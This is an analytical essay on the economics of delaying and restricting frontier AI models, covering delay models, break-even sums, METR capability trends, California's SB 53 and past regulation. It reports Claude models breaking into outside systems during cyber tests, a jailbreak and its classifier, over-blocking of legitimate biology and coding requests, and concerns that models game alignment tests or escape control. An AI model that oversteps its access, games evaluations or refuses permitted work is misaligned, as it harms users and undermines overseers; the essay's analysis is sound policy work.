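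The more serious difficulty in applying this record to AI is that regulators' forecasts usually counted equipment and running costs, but not discouraged investment or slower innovation. Harrington and colleagues also excluded these indirect costs from their comparison, because there were no reliable figures for individual rules. Opponents of AI restrictions worry mostly about these indirect costs. The record is therefore a reason to doubt high forecasts of what a safety test or a new safeguard will cost a developer, but it is much less help in judging a forecast that a restriction will drive away investment.

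Forecasters also tend to misjudge how firms will comply. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined studies of 13 major US environmental rules and found that, for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected. In a similar case in June 2026, Anthropic responded to an order about foreign nationals by switching its models off for everyone. Fraas and colleagues advise agencies to choose the outcomes, methods and data for an evaluation when they adopt a rule, because a thorough study is otherwise difficult. Officials who issue an emergency order in a single day can hardly plan an evaluation first, but they could plan one in the weeks before they decide whether to lift the order, and publish the plan with their decision.

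## When is delaying a model worth the cost?

A delay costs money from its first day, while its benefits are uncertain. The classic economic case for delay comes from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 studied whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how valuable it would be if left alone. They pointed out that society can still develop the area later if it waits, but can't undo the development.

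Suppose a government could build a dam worth $10 million, but the dam would flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth $4 million or $14 million. The valley's average value is $9 million, so building the dam looks better. But suppose waiting a year costs $1 million and reveals the valley's true value. The government then builds if the valley is worth $4 million, gaining $10 million, and preserves the valley if it is worth $14 million. The average is $12 million, or $11 million after the cost of waiting, which is still more than the $10 million from building at once. The $2 million gained before that cost is the option value of waiting, which is the benefit of postponing a costly, irreversible step until more is known.

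This argument applies to an AI model only if people learn something during the wait that could change what someone does, and if the release is hard to reverse. A developer can withdraw a closed model, although that can't undo an attack that has already happened. Nobody can take back an open-weight release, so waiting is worth more before one, other things being equal. The White House's August framework exempts open-weight releases.

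### Why economic models disagree about delay

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. Each sector can adopt it or wait. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back, so they suffer the damage permanently. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, and it learns this at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

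A sector should adopt if the damage it would suffer is below a threshold, L. The two economists derive this threshold in their *Online Appendix* (2024). If the sector's output with the new technology is set to 1, the formula becomes:

L = 1 + (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) × [(1 − b) / (μλη) − b / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>)]

Here b is the sector's output with the old technology, μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is dangerous, and η is the chance that an adopter can't switch back. The discount rate is ρ, and the growth rates of the new and old technologies are g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub>.

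With b = 2/3, μ = 50%, λ = 4%, η = 50%, ρ = 5%, g<sub>N</sub> = 3% and g<sub>O</sub> = 2%, the threshold is 1.22, so a sector should adopt only if the damage from a disaster would be no more than 122% of its output. If μ falls to 25%, the threshold rises to 1.89 and more sectors should adopt, which is why the best path in the model is gradual. Raising only g<sub>N</sub>, from 3% to 4%, lowers the threshold from 1.22 to 1.11, because the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology. Faster progress can therefore justify slower adoption, which Acemoglu and Lensman call paradoxical.

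The conclusion depends on what people learn just by waiting, and they learn slowly that way. With these numbers, μ would take about 27 years without a disaster to fall from 50% to 25%. A few weeks of delay can be worth it only if people learn much faster from testing.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI, and reaches nearly the opposite result. Delay then postpones the discovery of harms along with the benefits, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if it can be reversed. Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

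Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harm, which would take an average of two years of full use to discover. If no harm appears during a year of full use, the probability falls to 6.3%. If none appears during a year at a tenth of full use, it falls only to 9.6%, and after a year without any use it stays at 10%. But wider use also causes more damage if the harm is real.

Evidence from June 2026 fits both views. Amazon's researchers found their prompts only after Fable 5's launch, despite the long testing before it. But they were testers rather than ordinary customers, and could presumably have found the same prompts before launch if given access.

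Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves learning out. In the simpler of two models, a society decides how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a constant yearly risk δ of human extinction. Expected welfare is the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of the consumption reached:

e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>)

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as g is greater than δ × v, where g is the growth rate, δ is the extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today and considers growth of 10% a year with an extinction risk of 1%. In that case δ × v is about 6%, which is less than 10%, so the society goes ahead. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption, so at some point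 the society should stop.

In Jones's first model, how long a society should run the AI depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, the case that opens the summary by Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is about one in three. With a utility function that flattens faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), the society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, it should not run the AI at all in either case. In Jones's second model, AI can also lengthen lives, and the acceptable risk is much higher because running the AI can save lives as well as end them.

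In Jones's model the risk never falls, so there is no reason to delay. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option to pause. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code had found only local optima, and pausing is the best choice for some parameter values.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from waiting. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as news arrives. The proof assumes that scaling up is irreversible, so the result applies better to open-weight releases than to closed models. The result also favours delays that end when evidence comes in over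 delays of a fixed length.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a three-week delay costs $200 million a week in lost benefits, or $600 million in total. Testers use the time to find and repair flaws, which removes 30% of the chance of an attack that would do $20 billion of harm. If the chance of that attack without the delay is p, the expected saving is 0.3 × p × $20 billion, or $6 billion × p. The delay breaks even when p is 10%.

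The general formula is: break-even chance = total cost of the delay / (share of the chance removed × size of the harm). Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Benefits of $100 million a week | 5% |
| Benefits of $400 million a week | 20% |
| Six weeks of delay, with no extra protection | 20% |
| Delay removes 60% of the chance | 5% |
| Delay removes 10% of the chance | 30% |
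| Harm of $100 billion | 2% |
| Harm of $2 billion | 100% |

The weekly cost is easy to overstate because customers who do the same work three weeks later lose only part of its value. If half of the $600 million is only postponed, with no loss, the break-even chance falls to 5%. The hardest number to estimate is probably the share of the chance of an attack that the delay removes. If that share is below 3%, the delay isn't justified however likely an attack is.

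A delay that is worth it once may not be worth repeating. Suppose the chance of an attack is 20% and each three-week delay cuts the remaining chance by 30%. The first delay prevents $1.2 billion in expected harm and the second prevents $840 million. The third would prevent $588 million, slightly less than it costs, so the government should stop after six weeks.

If the attack is replaced with a catastrophe that kills a million people, the harm is $10 trillion at $10 million a life, which is close to the figures US agencies use. The break-even chance then falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Almost any delay would seem to pass this test if three weeks of work still removed 30% of the risk, but that is much less plausible for a catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent. If the work removes only 0.01% of the risk, the break-even chance is 60%. Small reductions in risk are valuable when the harm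 is very large, but someone still has to show that the delay produces a reduction.

### Does anyone use the time for safety?

One objection to delay is that waiting alone produces no knowledge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) formalizes this objection by modeling a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. It assumes that having an AI model of a given ability in the world carries a risk every month, and that each advance to a stronger model carries a further risk, however slowly the advance comes. It also assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks.

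If the laboratory pauses its research and gives all its computing power to customers, the monthly risk continues and the next advance is as risky as before, so the total risk rises. In reality, people outside the laboratory may learn something in the meantime, and defenders may patch their systems, but the laboratory learns nothing from the pause.

Gan then works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development goes at full speed. If safety research is as productive as those judgments imply, devoting all computing power to it halves the danger every 2.9 months. Bringing the riskiest model's monthly risk under a ceiling of roughly 1% takes about 5.8 halvings, or at least 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and Gan allows 12 more before a rival catches up, so the deadline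 is 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, it is impossible to meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures are useful mainly for showing how much depends on that productivity. They support pairing a delay with a specified programme of work over delaying alone. The June suspension partly met this standard because Anthropic trained a new classifier while its models were offline, but nobody had specified that work in advance.

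### Computing power accumulates during a pause

Opponents of pauses also warn of a "compute overhang". Chip factories and data-centre builders keep working while a pause holds back training. When the pause ends, developers can start much larger training runs than before, so capabilities jump. People then get less time to study the intermediate models, which may be the ones they would have learned most from.

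The size of the effect depends on how long the pause lasts. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it would grow by about 8% in three weeks and fourfold in a year. Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a fourfold increase would double the speed. A laboratory that resumed without limits after a year's pause would therefore recover part of the lost time.

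The same growth is an advantage if a regulator limits how developers use it. In Gan's model, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original month-by-month path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. The overhang is therefore a reason to end a long pause gradually, under a limit on research computing power, but not a decisive argument against pausing.

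Some critics of pauses predict almost the reverse of an overhang. The forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment drives AI progress in the short run, that a pause would scare investors away, and that the industry would struggle to recover. If so, far fewer chips would accumulate during a pause. A pause could cause either a sudden jump in progress or a lasting slowdown, but a critic can't give both objections full weight against the same pause.

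### Delays to defensive uses

A model that helps attackers find flaws in software also helps defenders find and fix them, so delaying the model can delay those fixes. Delay can also hold back medical treatments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down, but also recalls a father who died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

The break-even calculation should include these losses because they can change whether a delay is worth its cost. Suppose the $20 billion attack has a 10% chance of happening. The three-week delay lowers that chance by three percentage points, which is worth $600 million and just covers the delay's cost. If defenders would have used the model in those weeks to lower the chance by one point themselves, the delay's net benefit is only two points, or $400 million, which is less than it costs. The chance of attack at which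 the delay breaks even then rises from 10% to 13.3%.

Giving defenders access first, as in Project Glasswing, can avoid much of this loss. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests an emergency exception in which an auditor could clear one specific version of a model early to respond to a particular incident, such as damage from another model. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Neither solution helps defenders without early access, such as a small hospital with no security team.

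### A delayed release is not delayed training

When a government holds back a release, the developer can usually continue to use the model internally and train its successor. The delay protects the public from misuse in the meantime, but it does little about dangers that arise inside the developer, such as losing control of a model. Customers may also face a larger jump in capability when the next model comes out, because development continued during the delay.

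Internal use of a model matters more as AI does more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

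### How much capability is a month worth?

METR also provides a way to express delays in terms of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A delay of d months therefore corresponds to a factor of 2<sup>d/3.6</sup>:

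| Delay | Growth in time horizon over the same period |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| Three weeks | 14% |
| 60 days | 46% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| One year | about tenfold |

These figures show how much the leading models would improve if the trend continued. They equal the capability lost to a delay only if all progress stops. When a release is delayed, the figures show roughly how far the models available to the public fall behind the developer's own.

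The trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

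It is less clear how much progress a doubling of the time horizon represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A month's delay in 2026 may therefore hold back more real progress than a delay that lowered the horizon by the same percentage when horizons were a few minutes long.

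Work inside companies may also differ from METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times the task lengths OpenAI reports for its own work at an 80% success rate, and 41 times those Google reports. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If growth stays slower than predicted, the table overstates how much practical ability is lost to a delay.

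### A 60-to-90-day wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive suggests that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model internally to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

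The wait still allows customers to use the model from the start. Before the model contributes to a stronger one, they could discover the kinds of harm that Gans says only use reveals. In this respect, the value of learning is a better argument for the proposal than for a delayed release. The main drawback is that later models arrive later.

How much later has to be estimated. The developer's researchers would work more slowly during the delay, but they could still get a lot done with the previous model. If models improved smoothly along METR's trend, a model 60 days behind the newest would have about 68% of its time horizon, and one 90 days behind would have about 57%.

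In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay AI milestones. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. These are medians of wide distributions. A 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay can exceed the length of a single wait because the wait slows each round of improvement. The two sets of results agree, but they are not independent because both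 come from the same model.

By contrast, Lifland's estimate for a six-week delay to a pretraining run (the main stage of training) is only two to three days if other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The activity a rule delays can therefore matter much more than the length of the delay.

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would gain less time than that. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day commitment inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland favours pausing AI research and then negotiating a slowdown lasting many years. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

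By a rough estimate based on Gan's scenario, four months with all computing power devoted to safety would let the laboratory complete fewer than one and a half of the 5.8 halvings it needs. A waiting period does not redirect computing power in this way, so its direct contribution would be smaller.

A delay could be worth its cost even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly. At the earlier illustrative cost of $200 million a week, delaying later models by four months costs $3.6 billion, so it would break even if it lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.036 percentage points. If the later models were worth $20 billion a week, the delay would have to lower that chance by 3.6 points, which would require a much stronger claim about what testers can learn in 60 or 90 days.

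## Do restrictions bring lasting gains in safety?

While a restriction is in force, attackers can't use the model, but this protection ends when the model comes back. If somebody uses the time to build a better safeguard or test, that improvement can protect people for years. An evaluator has to measure this lasting protection separately, because it can be much larger than the temporary protection or close to zero.

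Suppose a model creates the same amount of risk every month. Suspending it for 19 days removes about 0.6 months' worth of that risk. A new safeguard that cuts the risk by 10%, and loses half its effect each year as attackers adapt, removes 1.7 months' worth in total, nearly three times as much as the suspension. If the safeguard loses half its effect every three months, it removes only 0.4 months' worth, less than the suspension.

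| Possible gain | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Less exposure (temporary) | Attacks the model would have helped with while it was unavailable |
| Better safeguards | Share of attacks new to the developer that get through, on this model and its successors |
| Evaluation capacity | Share of new models for which testers can put an upper limit on dangerous abilities before release |
| Incident reporting | Time from an incident to its discovery, and from discovery to a report |
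| Safety research | Reduction in failures on a fixed test, and the number of other developers that adopt the method |

### What the June suspension changed in the models

The main change to Fable 5 was a new classifier for the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that when the technique does get past the classifier, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company's announcement describes no new safeguard on Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models.

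The classifier's success rate of more than 99% is for a technique that Anthropic already knew and had trained it to catch. The rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch attacks nobody has tried yet, which are the ones that worried officials. When CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, it could have partly answered this question by running the same unfamiliar attacks against both, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include such a comparison.

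Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Someone whose request the classifier blocks may therefore get much the same help, unless that model's safeguards prevent it. By Anthropic's account of the risk, then, blocking this technique prevented almost no harm. The classifier could still be valuable if it also stops more serious jailbreaks that start the same way, but nobody has published a test of that.

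The drawbacks are easier to see. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day and ten come from attackers. If a stricter classifier raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 2% to 3%, it interrupts about 10,000 more legitimate requests each day to stop at most ten malicious ones. These numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags.

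Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, whose publisher was founded by Amazon board member Andrew Ng. Anthropic replied that it would send some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8 for now and try to separate misuse from legitimate work more accurately. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had said about its new cybersecurity classifier. The biology complaints are harder to blame on the suspension, since that classifier isn't meant for biology and Fable 5 had restricted some biology questions from its first day.

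No public evidence shows that the change has reduced actual harm. Such evidence would be hard to produce even with full access to Anthropic's records, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the suspension began, leaving almost no earlier period for comparison.

Some less visible changes may last longer than the classifier. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws, to collect jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began setting up a team to watch for such reports around the clock. These changes could shorten the time between discovering a new jailbreak and fixing it, and an evaluator could measure that time. But Anthropic had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

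The June agreement also gives government testers earlier access to new models, but access alone doesn't guarantee useful results. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Harder tests would be a lasting gain, since testers could use them on every developer's models.

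### California's SB 53 in its first year

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, limits developers far less than the June directive did, but it is a better test of whether rules can build lasting capacity. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With every new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

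Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, links to the portal for these reports. Developers use the same portal to submit periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which the public would otherwise hear about only if a company chose to discuss them.

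The frameworks and model reports are public, but almost everything sent through the portal is confidential. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from California's public records law. The governor and legislators can receive incident reports, though CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even their copies may be redacted. The emergency services office must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

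Employees could also provide evidence, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of workers the law protects and weakened the safeguards its critics had wanted.

The law's definition of an incident may also be too narrow. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. SB 53's definition mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophe, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It probably excludes these three cases, although a regulator would want to know about them as early warnings.

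*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It says that governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait for evidence leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies ways to check it. The study calls the law a critical first step but says California also needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development. A year after the law passed, several basic questions were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

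The study's contributors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a review from AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, reaches a similar view. The review, which also covers the laws in New York and Illinois, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and disclosure holds developers to their own commitments.

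Neither study estimates how much harm was prevented, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet, because SB 53 covers nearly all the large American developers and leaves no comparable group outside it. The law's most measurable result so far is paperwork, some of which is informative.

### How much can outsiders verify?

Preparing evidence for an outsider can uncover problems even before the outsider reads it. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a group of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. The group contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing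 else as serious.

Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse had a similar problem. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which made the company's protection against known chemical and biological weapons weaker than it had believed. An evaluator who had relied on the earlier assessment would have overestimated that protection.

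The 186-page risk report that disclosed this gap raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

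If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, that safety will disappear as models improve. The model would still get the same risk rating as one whose safety will last.

METR's three reviewers read the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version were likely to be too confident in it. The review was fairly brief and used no other internal data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it, but did neither.

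METR had much more access for its next assessments, published on November 5, but readers saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

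These disagreements show that the reviews are more than a formality. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But the public can't examine most of the evidence that matters, so it has to trust METR's judgement much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

Access is only part of the difficulty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to speak of "auditing" claims about loss of control, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could prove false. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on that kind of test.

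It is also hard to credit SB 53 with any of this. The law requires developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to involve any. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks much of the August report went beyond what Anthropic had to disclose, including its account of an episode in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. In October the company also voluntarily gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. A company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient, so an evaluator should check whether the access continues after the first seriously damaging review.

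### The 1962 drug amendments

Older rules in other industries offer decades of evidence instead of months. In 1962 the US Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs work, not just that they are safe. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A federal reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older safety rules, so the new law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, addressed a different problem from the one that prompted the law.

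Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient not sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A statistical model based on the earlier years predicted that the number would stay near its old level, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

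Patients could still benefit from having fewer new drugs if the missing ones didn't work. Peltzman tested this using sales. If many drugs from before 1962 didn't work, doctors should have found out and stopped prescribing them, so their sales should have fallen faster than those of later drugs. Peltzman found little sign of this and concluded that the law had prevented very little waste. The overall loss to patients was comparable to a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on drugs.

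The best reply to Peltzman came from the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 30%. One of them, Panalba, had been on sale for more than a decade, although it combined two antibiotics and worked no better than one of them alone. Many patients recover without treatment, so doctors can easily believe that a useless drug works, and steady sales are poor evidence that it does. The review isn't a full answer to Peltzman, however, because it included many combinations and copies of older drugs, while he counted only new ingredients.

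Peltzman's estimate of the cost is also probably too high. Introductions of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and were already falling when the law passed. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly halved research productivity, which is a large effect but well short of the full sixfold decline.

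The drop in new drugs caused by the 1962 law was visible within a decade, while counting the ineffective drugs took more than 20 years. Neither side measured what may be the law's most valuable effect, that controlled trials became the normal way to find out whether a drug works. An early evaluation of an AI restriction could also underestimate its benefits, because missing products are easy to count but the value of a better testing method takes years to establish.

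### Liability for medical implants

Rules can also affect companies that nobody meant to restrict. Around 1990, patients began suing over defective jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company that went bankrupt. Their lawyers turned to DuPont, a chemical company that had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants further alarmed suppliers, and large ones stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

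Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly, since implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

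The same two economists found nearly the opposite in another part of medicine. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) examines CT scanners after news broke in 2009 that some American hospitals had given patients far too much radiation. Manufacturers responded by patenting more ways to reduce radiation and releasing more new products.

One plausible explanation is that scanner manufacturers could make their product safer and sell the improvement, while DuPont could not change the design of a jaw implant and could only refuse to supply it. This suggests putting pressure on whoever can fix the problem and asking for something achievable. In June, officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody can bypass, which leaves a developer with the only option DuPont had, withholding the product.

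### Safer models or better paperwork?

The idea that rules can make companies more inventive is known as the Porter hypothesis, after the business scholar Michael Porter. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argues that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to innovations that offset part of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than all of it. One of its examples is Dutch flower growers, who were polluting soil and groundwater with pesticides and fertiliser. Under pressure from regulators, they moved to greenhouses that recirculate water, which reduced pollution and improved the flowers.

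Economists usually separate the claim that rules cause some innovation from the stronger claim that rules leave companies better off, for which the evidence is mixed. Even support for the weaker claim can depend on whether innovation is measured by research spending or by what the research produces. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries facing higher compliance costs later spent more on research but did not obtain more patents.

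Companies' inventions depend on what the rules reward. Before 1990, new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed a set share of sulphur dioxide, and a plant gained nothing by removing more. Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that inventors in those years made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution. Once tradable permits let plants profit from each extra ton removed, newly patented designs did improve removal. By analogy, a developer that must block one reported jailbreak will look for the cheapest way to block it, while one that regulators judge on unfamiliar attacks has a reason to build stronger safeguards.

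Critics of safety rules expect companies to produce documents instead of becoming safer. Surgery provides an unusually clear example from Ontario, where hospitals evidently found it easier to fill in a safety checklist than to change how their teams worked. In an earlier study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when surgical teams began using such a checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to use one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined 101 of these hospitals. They reported almost perfect compliance, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been chance.

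SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise them for breaking their published frameworks but not for keeping them modest. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of doing this. Calvin says the company was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. He also objects that the latest version of the voluntary policy drops earlier promises to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility, and points out that Anthropic supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version.

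Developers sometimes improve safety when no rule requires it. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to work on safety after the incidents of summer 2026. They may have feared future regulation, but they may also have been embarrassed that models had broken into other people's computers.

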